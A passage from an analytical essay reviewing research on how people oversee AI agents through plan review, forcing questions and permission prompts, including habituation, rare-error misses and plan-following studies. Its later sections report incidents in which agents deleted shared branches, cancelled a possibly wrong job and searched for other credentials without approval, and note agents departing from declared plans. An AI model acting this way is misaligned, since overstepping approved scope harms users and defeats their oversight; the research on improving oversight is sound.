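The paper's appendix has a more careful analysis of accuracy, which accounts for repeated answers from the same person and for differences between people and tasks. This analysis ranks the groups in the reverse order.

| | Adjusted accuracy | Odds of accurate feedback, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumption question** | 33% | 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75) |
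| **Both** | 42% | 0.67 (0.42 to 1.07) |
| **Control** | 52% | – |
| **What-if question** | 58% | 1.24 (not significant) |

At face value, the adjusted results show that the assumption question cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half. Yet the paper describes these results as consistent with the raw ones and still recommends the question.

Statistical adjustment can change a result, but it seldom reverses the order of four groups in a randomised experiment. One possible explanation is that the analysis coded the outcome backwards and estimated the chance of a mistake. Several details fit this:

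- The raw results show lower accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, while the model shows higher accuracy on them.
- The model has open-minded people giving less accurate feedback, which would be surprising.
- Two passages in the appendix interpret low odds as meaning fewer mistakes.

But other passages, including the appendix's statement of its key finding, interpret them as lower accuracy. One result also counts against the explanation that the coding was reversed. In the published model, people high in Need for Cognition, who enjoy thinking, were slightly but not significantly more accurate. If the coding were reversed, they would have been slightly less accurate.

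If the coding was reversed, adjusted accuracy was 67% with the assumption question and 48% in the control group, so the question clearly improved accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues do not mention a coding error, so the reversal is a guess.

The p-values for the comparisons between groups are also inconsistent. The model gives p = 0.002 for the difference between the assumption question and the control, but a second test of the same difference, corrected for multiple comparisons, gives p = 0.33. Such a correction should not raise the p-value that much. The same set of tests gives a lower p-value (0.06) for the nine-point gap between the assumption question and both questions together than for the 19-point gap between the assumption question and the control.

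Reanalysing the original data could settle the matter. Until someone does, the experiment is weak evidence that the assumption question works better than the what-if question, and it does not show that either question is better than none.

### Workload and preferences

The forcing questions did not make the tasks noticeably harder. Ratings of overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups. People found the assumption question alone less mentally demanding than the two questions together, but not significantly less demanding than the what-if question.

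Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, even though the combination did not significantly improve their reviews. According to the abstract, people also found the what-if question more helpful than the assumption question, but that difference was not significant.

Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 other people as they reviewed the app report and the drug essay. Each person reviewed both documents with the assumption question, with the what-if question and with no question, in varying order.

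| | Assumption | What-if | No question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liked most** | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| **Best for reviewing critically** | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| **Least useful** | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| **Would keep for everyday work** | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Two more people wanted to keep both questions for everyday work.

One participant skimmed the draft of the app report and did not know how to start checking it. Prompted by the assumption question, this person went back to a step where the AI seemed to assume it had information that was not in the source material. The participant said the question had made the review more structured, but still preferred no question in everyday work. Another complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

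The interviews also show how easily people overlook a plan. Five of the 12 concentrated on the draft first, and three consulted the plan only when needed. The forcing questions made people look at steps they had skipped, and often at the source material too. This is the most encouraging evidence in the paper, because checking the plan against the source is how a reviewer would catch the planted errors. But people may be more thorough when a researcher is listening, and in the second and third rounds they were reviewing plans they had already seen.

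Participants did not always use the questions as intended. Many used the what-if question to double-check the plan's logic and spent little time working out what a failure would lead to.

### Seeing the draft before judging the plan

Everyone in the experiment saw the finished draft before answering the forcing question, but a worker who reviews an agent's plan has to decide before there is any result.

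The draft could have made errors easier to find. The draft about the productivity app described a largely positive user experience and praised how notes synced between devices, while the reviews contained many complaints about syncing. A participant could notice this without reading the plan. But a polished draft could also make a bad plan seem to have worked. The experiment had no group that saw the plan alone, so it cannot show which effect was stronger.

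The office worker's equivalent of the draft would be a preview of the folder after the agent's changes, with a list of everything the agent would delete. Without a preview, the worker has to imagine what "delete duplicates" will do to several hundred files.

Ghosh and colleagues also made sure that each draft reproduced the error in its plan and that a sound plan led to a sound draft. Anyone who caught the error in the plan had therefore caught the error in the result. But agents can also make mistakes while carrying out a sound plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single action, such as the wrong file name in a command to delete a file.

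### When an AI writes the forcing questions

GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the answer options for the assumption question. For each step, it had to produce the underlying assumptions and one distractor. Software that reviews thousands of different plans would probably have to generate its questions in a similar way, because nobody could write them all by hand.

Some of the results contained careless mistakes. One option for the app report mentions a 300-word limit that the task does not contain. In the published materials, three questions quote the wrong step. One of them should be about a planted error, sorting the Anne Frank article into themes, but it quotes the harmless first step instead.

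Other options nearly revealed the error. The two answers about the app report contrast "highlighting positives" with "a balanced view", which is what was wrong with that step. Writing questions for the council summary was harder because a missing step has no question attached to it. Even so, an option for the final step reads "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness", although the task had asked for action items. Anyone who remembered the task would find this a strong hint about what the plan lacked.

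The assumption question may therefore have worked partly by pointing to the errors, much as the checklist of 25 diagnoses gave doctors possibilities to consider. The what-if question used a fixed template with no hints. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that examining assumptions suits plan review better than testing hypotheses, but their two questions differed in both the hints they gave and the kind of thinking they required. An assumption question with a blank box for the answer would have been a fairer comparison.

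Hints are useful if they are reliable, but an agent that could reliably point to its own errors could usually correct them before showing the plan. In the experiment, GPT-4o was instructed to make its mistakes. In ordinary use, the agent has not detected the error in its plan, and the misunderstanding behind it can carry over into the question. An agent that treats any two files with the same name as duplicates might offer the worker the options "Duplicates waste storage space" and "Colleagues prefer a shorter list of files". Thinking about both could make the worker more confident in a step that will delete the contract.

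A second model could write the options without seeing the first model's reasoning, though it might make the same mistake. A fixed question such as "How will the agent decide that two files are duplicates?" avoids this problem for deletions, but only if someone anticipated that kind of error.

### Letting people edit the plan

Many current products let users change a plan as well as approve or reject it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that carried out everyday tasks in a simulation. Half the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of each plan, while the other half had to accept the plan as it was. Within each half, some participants also checked the agent's actions one at a time and could correct them, while the agent worked alone for the rest. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

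The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old when the study came out and is far weaker than the models in current agents. Its plans for setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan were sound. The other three had flaws:

- The currency plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped the second transaction.
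- The credit card plan lacked a step to look up the full card number.
- The TV repair plan ended with an unnecessary step to notify the user, for which the agent had no suitable action. In the published example, it requested the repair twice.

The last two flaws are a missing step and an irrelevant one, as in the writing experiment. The flaw in the currency plan is harder to classify. The plan seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent turns steps into actions, which participants had learned only from a short tutorial.

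He et al. graded each plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. In the table below, each range spans the averages of the two relevant groups. The trust figures come from participants who could not edit the plans. For flawed plans, those figures are derived from the published share of participants who correctly distrusted the plan.

| Task | Grade of the original plan | Average grade after editing | Trusted the original plan |
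|---|---|---|---|
| **Currency exchange** | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 80–89% |
| **Credit card payment** | 3 | 2.9 | 79–89% |
| **TV repair** | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 90–97% |
| **Alarms** | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 94–97% |
| **Flights** | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 84–87% |
| **Trip to Japan** | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% |

On average, these people trusted 87% of the sound plans and 87% of the flawed ones. Their detection rate was 13%, and their discrimination between the two (d′) was about zero. They had some reason to be more careful with the flawed plans, which were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier.

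The grades are an imperfect guide to which plans deserved trust. With nobody intervening, the agent completed the credit card task 78% of the time, even though, according to the paper's appendix, it could not do so without the missing step. The people who trusted that plan were therefore usually right about the outcome. Even with that plan excluded, however, participants trusted the other two flawed plans about 89% of the time.

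Being able to edit the plans did not improve people's judgement. Their trust matched a plan's quality in about 50% of cases, whether or not they could edit it. One participant who could edit admitted to mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine".

### When editing makes a sound plan worse

Editing significantly improved only the currency plan. It significantly lowered the average grades of the TV repair plan and of the three plans that had started with perfect grades and could only get worse. Editing had mixed effects on whether the agent completed the tasks.

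| Task completed correctly | No user involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Currency exchange** | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| **Credit card payment** | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| **TV repair** | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| **Alarms** | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| **Flights** | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| **Trip to Japan** | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| **Average** | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

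Being able to edit the plan significantly raised success on the currency task and significantly lowered it on the alarm task. The other differences between people who could and could not edit were not significant, nor was the difference in their average success. Nearly nine in ten people who could edit the currency plan still got the wrong result, even though its flaw guaranteed failure if left uncorrected.

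Checking the agent's actions helped most with the trip, where the plan was sound but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary. More care with the plan could not have prevented that mistake.

Participants may have damaged the plans by removing details the agent needed. Across the two editing groups, they deleted steps 394 times but added them only 183 times and split them 126 times. One participant called the plans "far, far too detailed". For example, a line that repeats an alarm's time looks redundant to a person, but the agent may get the time from that line.

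A bad edit can do more harm than rejecting a sound plan, because the agent then carries out a faulty plan with the user's approval. The office worker might shorten "delete duplicates, keeping the newest copy of each file" to "delete duplicates" and leave the agent to decide which copy to keep.

People who could edit also reported significantly more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and felt less confident about the plans. They were no better at telling which plans to distrust, and lower confidence would be useful only if it were selective. Neither editing plans nor checking actions had a significant effect on general trust in the agent.

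These success rates have little bearing on current agents, which are unlikely to skip a transaction because it shares a step with another. Editing could become a bigger problem as agents improve, because more of their plans will be sound and users will have more chances to damage one. But a stronger agent might notice that an edit had removed something important and ask about it.

He and colleagues did not require anyone to edit the plan, so their study does not test a forcing function. It still suggests that a compulsory edit would be a bad forcing function. Requiring people to answer a question is safer, because a careless answer does not change the plan.

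### More recent studies

Some of the harm from editing may depend on how people edit. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) has users revise a plan for a group of AI agents either by describing the change in words or by adding, changing and removing steps directly. It evaluates whether the changes matched what users intended and how much effort they took. It also gives each plan a point for every essential step, up to three. Unlike an overall grade or a trust rating, this scoring could show whether users notice a missing step.

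People can also miss defects if they wait to review the finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that caused no obvious failure. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

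The office worker would have to look for the contract by name to find out that it was gone from the tidied folder. A forcing question about the plan would be most useful if it made the worker think to check for the contract while the file still existed.

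## What repeated approval requests do to attention

People in the plan-review experiments judged only five or six plans each. Someone who works with an agent all day may see that many in a morning, along with dozens of permission prompts. A forcing question that makes them stop and think at first may get an automatic answer within a few days.

Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt as it keeps appearing. Rarity has a similar effect, because people search less thoroughly for errors that almost never occur. Suppose the agent asks the worker to approve 300 deletions one at a time, and number 280 is the signed contract. By then the worker has seen nearly the same prompt 279 times. The worker has also learned to expect harmless deletions, and would have learned this even if every prompt had looked different. Redesigning the prompt might therefore restore some attention, but it would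 not give the worker more reason to expect a problem.

### Habituation

Hospital ordering software warns doctors about risky drugs and combinations, and most of these alerts let the doctor continue. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The clinicians may still have been reading them, because many alerts concern risks that don't matter for the patient in question. But rightly dismissing many alerts in a row can make dismissing the next one a habit.

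In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested whether a security dialog could hold people's attention. They paid people on Mechanical Turk to review three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which seemed to need new software, and a dialog asked for permission to install it. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft" for others.

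Some versions of the dialog only highlighted the publisher's name. Others blocked the "install" option until the participant had waited for an animation, moved the mouse across the name or retyped it. The researchers counted a design as successful only if it put people off suspicious software more than genuine software. Most of the blocking designs succeeded, and the best ones cut by up to half the share of people who made the less safe choice. In a second experiment, adding five seconds to one design's delay didn't improve it, because the longer wait put people off safe requests as much as suspicious ones.

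The researchers then tested repetition by giving new participants five minutes to answer the same dialog as many times as they could. A line of text showed how many dialogs they had dismissed, and "yes" was the only answer available. After many repetitions, the line changed to an instruction to choose "no".

| Dialog | Followed the new instruction the first time it appeared |
|---|---|
| **Plain** | 14% |
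| **High-contrast text** | 15% |
| **Wait after an animation pointing to the text** | 59% |
| **Move the mouse across the text** | 58% |
| **Retype the text** | 73% |

High-contrast text had worked surprisingly well on people who saw it once, but after repetition it was no better than the plain dialog.

Everyone in that experiment had seen the dialog many times, so the results could not show how much attention had fallen. *Harder to Ignore?*, published a year later by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups who saw only a few repetitions. With the plain dialog, further repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. It also reduced responses to some of the other designs, but not to the two that made people interact with the changing text itself.

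This is good evidence that a forcing function can survive repetition, at least for a few minutes. Nobody in these experiments retyped text every day for months, and some people might learn to do it without thinking, like a doctor who copies a patient's initials from the screen. Participants also only had to notice the text, because it told them what to do. If the worker had to retype "delete 41 duplicates", they would probably notice the number but still wouldn't know whether the contract was one of the 41.

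Changing how a prompt looks can also slow habituation. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) describes research, including a week-long experiment, in which people paid less attention to security warnings the more they saw them. Slight changes in the warnings' appearance led people to notice and follow them 20% more of the time.

### Rare errors

Psychologists have studied how rarity affects detection mainly through visual search, in which people report whether each of a series of cluttered images contains a target. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same pattern with baggage scans, road hazards and medical images.

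Expertise does not remove the effect. In an experiment reported in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers mixed into their ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

People can also miss a rare kind of target even when they see other targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of items from kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a worker who regularly catches an agent choosing bad file names might still miss the first plan that deletes something important.

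When targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, so they make fewer false alarms but also fewer correct detections. They also look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that an image in a screening task stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. An agent's plan does too, so the reviewer has time to find the error, but stops looking too early.

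Some of these misses are slips. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people who searched for rare targets got used to answering quickly, and often realised just afterwards that they had seen one. They missed few targets when they could correct their last answer. An agent could therefore wait a few seconds before acting on an approval, so that the user can withdraw it. That would help a user who notices the word "delete" just after pressing the button, but not one who never read that line.

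Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was adding short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, planting extra images known to contain cancer was no better than having two people read every scan, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Making people respond more slowly did not improve detection, which suggests that a forcing function that only makes people wait may not help either.

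Rarer errors still do less damage overall. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets when half the images contain one, but only 3 of 10 when 1% do. An agent that makes fewer mistakes is safer even if its user catches a smaller share of them, though the review then adds less to that safety.

Judging a plan involves more than spotting an object, so these miss rates may not apply to plan review. But if the effect does apply, experiments on AI advice probably exaggerate how many errors people would catch at work. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions in the meal experiment, and at least half of the plans in both plan-review studies had flaws. A worker whose agent produces one faulty plan in fifty would have much less reason to look for flaws.

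### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

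The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this decline, but so could the rarity of dangerous commands. Each safe prompt made the next one more familiar and also gave the tester another reason to expect no danger.

Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before either effect had much time to build up. Repetition within the session therefore explains only a small part of the failure. The testers may have arrived with habits formed over months of using agents, or may not have understood the command. They may also not have cared, since they were working in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably check more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made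 them more careful than usual.

The decline from 17% to 5% is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the two figures therefore come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's position was random, or how many testers saw it early or late. If it appeared after a fixed amount of time, people who clicked through prompts quickly would have seen more prompts before reaching it. The group that saw the command after many prompts would then include more careless testers, and would detect fewer commands even if nobody's attention had changed. Random placement would have largely avoided this problem.

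Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so readers cannot calculate how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at the same rate, those who had seen 50 or more prompts were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one.

Anthropic published the results to argue for replacing manual prompts with an automated check, which became the default on several Claude Code plans from August 14. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported in March 2026 that it missed 17% of a small set of risky actions from real sessions.

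In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, about the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. Anthropic also has an interest in the result of the tester experiment, which is a reason to want that repeated independently too. However, the detection rate would have to be several times higher before manual prompts looked like a reliable safeguard.

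### Fewer prompts in plain language

People did much better in a smaller experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Yan presented the actions in two orders, which kept the unrequested ones from clustering at the end.

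Participants who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the unrequested ones. That gives a discrimination score (d′) of about 1.8, far above the 0.2 to 0.5 in the meal experiment. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants were not looking for rare events, and 18 prompts may be too few for much habituation. The prompts also explained what each action would do. The study did not vary these features separately, so it cannot show which of them helped.

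Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. In this group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome, while only 21% allowed the public post.

Two other groups saw fewer prompts. In one, an AI model approved eight necessary actions and left the rest to the participant. In the other, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

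| | Approve every action | AI approves some | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts per person** | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| **Share of prompts that were for unrequested actions** | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| **Share of those prompts approved** | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The second and third groups approved more of the unrequested actions they saw than the first group did. They should have been more careful if attention depended only on the number of prompts and the rarity of problems. The difference between the first two groups could easily be chance, but the higher rate in the third group is harder to attribute to chance.

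Part of the reason is that people who chose "never" for a category did not see prompts about it, so the people who did see them were probably more permissive. But the group with rules also blocked fewer unrequested actions in total, 40% compared with 60% for people asked to approve every action, even counting those their rules blocked automatically. Perhaps people who had asked the agent to check with them felt that they had already taken precautions. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules.

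The rules mostly postponed decisions, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. People then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Showing users fewer and more relevant requests, for example by checking only selected plans, may still help, but Yan's results don't show that people will examine the remaining requests more closely.

### Why people reject more plans than prompts

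In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. In March, the company had reported a 93% approval rate for prompts. The mix of users and commands may have changed, so the increase does not show that people became less careful.

A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the commands if 97% of them were safe, so that approval rate does not prove carelessness. The tester experiment is better evidence because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous.

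For the same reason, the 39% rejection rate doesn't show how often users catch faulty plans. If 20 of every 100 plans are faulty, the 39 that users reject could include all 20 or none of them. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, or because reading it made them realise they had asked for the wrong thing. Claude Code also lets users keep planning instead of approving a plan, so refinement may account for many of the rejections.

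Plans and permission prompts also differ in ways that have nothing to do with attention. A plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, while a prompt to run a routine test offers little to disagree with. Many people who see a plan switched to plan mode because they wanted to review one, whereas permission prompts interrupt people who are trying to do something else.

The 39% does show that many users don't approve plans automatically. A forcing question about a plan would therefore be more likely to get a considered answer than the same question attached to every command. That advantage could fade if users had to answer the question for every plan, or if agents improved so much that users rarely found anything to change.

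### How users avoid prompts

Many people deal with repeated prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules let it run any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Sixty-two percent of users had chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

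Approval can go wrong, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows in an analysis of 290 reports about agents and file systems. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and prompts with too little information for users to make a decision played a part in 31, with some reports in both groups. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

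A forcing function that made the user read such a prompt carefully would achieve little, because the danger is inside the script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show only a command's raw text on a single line. Technical users may be able to judge the command, but other people typically cannot. The office worker would understand "delete Contract_signed.pdf" much more easily than a command that deletes every file matching a pattern.

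Experienced Claude Code users automatically approve its actions more often than new users, but they also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used the agent about 750 times. The share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9% between the same two groups.

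Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems. That may be sensible for work that is easy to undo. It is much less safe when the agent is deleting files, because the contract may be gone before the worker can interrupt. The figures also compare different people, and those who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

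Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily take the same care with its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

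Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and for how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, so some other difference between the groups probably explains the gap. But the result does not support the idea that warning people about agents is enough to make them check.

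Developers who inspected code changes line by line were more careful with several of the riskiest types of action, such as destructive commands. These developers may be more careful in general. Wu and colleagues also suggest that the list of changes gives them something concrete to check before they approve.

### What practitioners say about their decisions

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues examined how software practitioners decide whether to grant an agent's requests. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of their behaviour.

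| | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| **Read requests carefully** | 47.7% |
| **Skim requests** | 33.6% |
| **Approve by default** | 20.6% |
| **Have become less careful over time** | 33.6% |
| **Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges** | 76.6% |
| **Look harder at unexpected requests** | 63.6% |

These answers are self-reports, and many people probably overestimate their care. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers stopped the dangerous command. The comparison is rough because the samples and settings differ, but it is a good reason to measure a forcing function by the errors people catch rather than by whether they say it made them more careful.

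The interviews describe both habituation and pressure to avoid prompts. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but saw so many similar requests that they "stopped caring". Another objected that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third skipped reading altogether when work was due in three hours.

When people cannot read everything, it makes sense to look harder at deletions and unexpected requests. But this depends on recognising which requests are risky. The worker would probably pause at a prompt that named the signed contract, but "Remove duplicate 280 of 300" makes the same deletion look as routine as the 279 the worker has already approved.

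Some software uses a person's past approvals to predict what they will allow. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a deadline rather than a settled preference. If the agent treated the first 279 clicks as permission to stop asking, it would delete the contract without a prompt, even though the worker may not have read the requests they approved.

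## Why an approved plan may not match what the agent does

Reading every request carefully is not enough if the agent then does something the reviewer did not anticipate. A user reviewing a plan is judging a description of later actions, whereas a doctor reconsidering a diagnosis is judging the diagnosis itself. The agent makes many of the important decisions after the user has approved the plan.

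### A sound plan and the wrong job

Anthropic describes an incident in which a user told an agent "cancel my job". The job was a program running on a cluster of shared computers. The agent looked up the cluster's jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That may not have been the job the user meant, and it could have belonged to someone else.

Suppose the agent had first shown the user this plan:

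1. List the jobs on the cluster.
2. Find the user's job.
3. Cancel it.
4. Check that it has stopped.

The plan does what the user asked, in a sensible order. It has the agent look before it acts and check the result afterwards. It contains none of the errors that Ghosh and colleagues planted in their writing plans, and a careful reviewer would be right to approve it.

The agent makes the mistake in step 2, when it treats a similar name as proof that the job is the user's. Perhaps the user's job, "ranker-test", finished an hour ago, and the closest remaining match is a colleague's "ranker-test-2". The agent wrote the plan before it listed the jobs, so the plan didn't contain the wrong name for a reviewer to catch.

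A forcing question about what step 2 assumes might have helped the user realise that the agent needed a way to tell whose job was whose. The user could then have supplied the job's number. But the user would have had to suspect that a similar job existed. Asked what would happen if step 3 failed, most people would probably picture their own job continuing to run, not a colleague's job being stopped.

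### Vague steps and changing circumstances

In another incident in Anthropic's account, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a software project, some on the user's own computer and some on a shared server. The agent listed the shared branches, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

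A plan with the step "delete old branches" would not have exposed the difference, because a step that repeats the user's words tends to look right to the user, whatever the agent takes them to mean. The step "delete duplicates" in the office worker's folder plan has the same weakness.

Agents also change course when they learn something new. In a third incident, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials without asking. It was still pursuing the user's goal, but the user had not approved this method. Forbidding every departure from a plan would not solve the problem, because an agent planning to tidy a folder cannot predict every file that will not open.

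Sometimes the plan stays the same but the files change after approval. Suppose a shared folder holds two versions of a budget, and the newer one is correct when the worker approves the plan. Five minutes later, a colleague opens last year's version to check a figure and accidentally saves it, which makes it the newest copy. The agent then keeps that copy, as the plan requires, and deletes the current budget. The agent can also cause such changes itself. On some computers, opening a file resets its last-opened date, so an agent that opens files to compare them in step 2 may leave fewer to archive in step 3.

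### How closely agents follow their plans

Many agents depart from their plans even when nothing unusual happens. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which SWE-agent, a coding agent, tried to fix bugs in real software using GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. The agent's standard instructions contained a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and test the fix. Nothing in the agent's software enforced this plan. The model chose each action based on its current context, where file contents and error messages accumulated and could outweigh the plan.

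The researchers scored compliance as the cube root of the product of three numbers: the share of planned phases that appeared at all, the share that appeared in the right order, and a number that falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, fixes the bug and stops still gets a middling score of (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63, even though it has skipped both tests, which were the plan's only safeguards.

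Devstral-small generally kept to the four phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test, and the DeepSeek models often wrote it before looking for the relevant code. When the researchers changed the plan to put the reproduction test after the fix, Devstral-small often still wrote it first. When they removed the test from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still wrote one in some runs, so a user who deletes a step during plan review cannot assume that the agent will leave it out.

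Departing from the plan is not always a mistake. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the test on easier bugs, and its successful runs followed the plan no more closely than its failed runs. Successful runs by Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, however, followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps raised success rates across the models.

The agent's designers wrote the plan in that study. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write their own plans. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and gave each plan to an ordinary agent that could read it but did not have to follow it. A run counted as following the plan only if every step that the researchers' software could match to an action happened in the planned order, though the agent could take extra actions in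 between.

| Runs that followed the plan (range across the three models) | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated household chores (ALFWorld)** | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| **Website tasks (Mind2Web)** | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| **Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified)** | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| **Website tasks (WebArena)** | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

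Longer plans would do worse on this measure even if every step were equally reliable, because a single skipped step makes the whole run count as a failure. An agent that carries out each step in order 85% of the time would complete a five-step plan 44% of the time and a ten-step plan 20% of the time. The drop for household chores is steeper, perhaps because tasks with longer plans tend to be harder. The models tested are fairly small, and those used in leading agents may follow their plans more closely.

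The exact percentages are also uncertain because two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly about which ones had followed the plan (Cohen's κ = 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The software agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. In the SWE-agent study, people and software agreed almost perfectly about which phase each action belonged to. It seems much easier to classify an agent's actions than to tell whether it has carried out a particular plan.

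Whether an agent is found to have followed its plan also depends on how strict the judge is. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) counts an omitted step as a failure even if the result is just as good without it. In one of its examples, a search agent gave a final answer without doing the investigation its latest plan called for.

Oota and colleagues found that the quality of a plan was a poor guide to whether the task would succeed. They had an AI model grade plans for household chores from 0 to 3, and the correlation between grade and success never exceeded 0.18. Most plans scored well, so there was little variation in the grades to correlate with success. Still, a reviewer who shared the grader's judgement would have learned almost nothing about which tasks would fail.

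### Reasons that the plan leaves out

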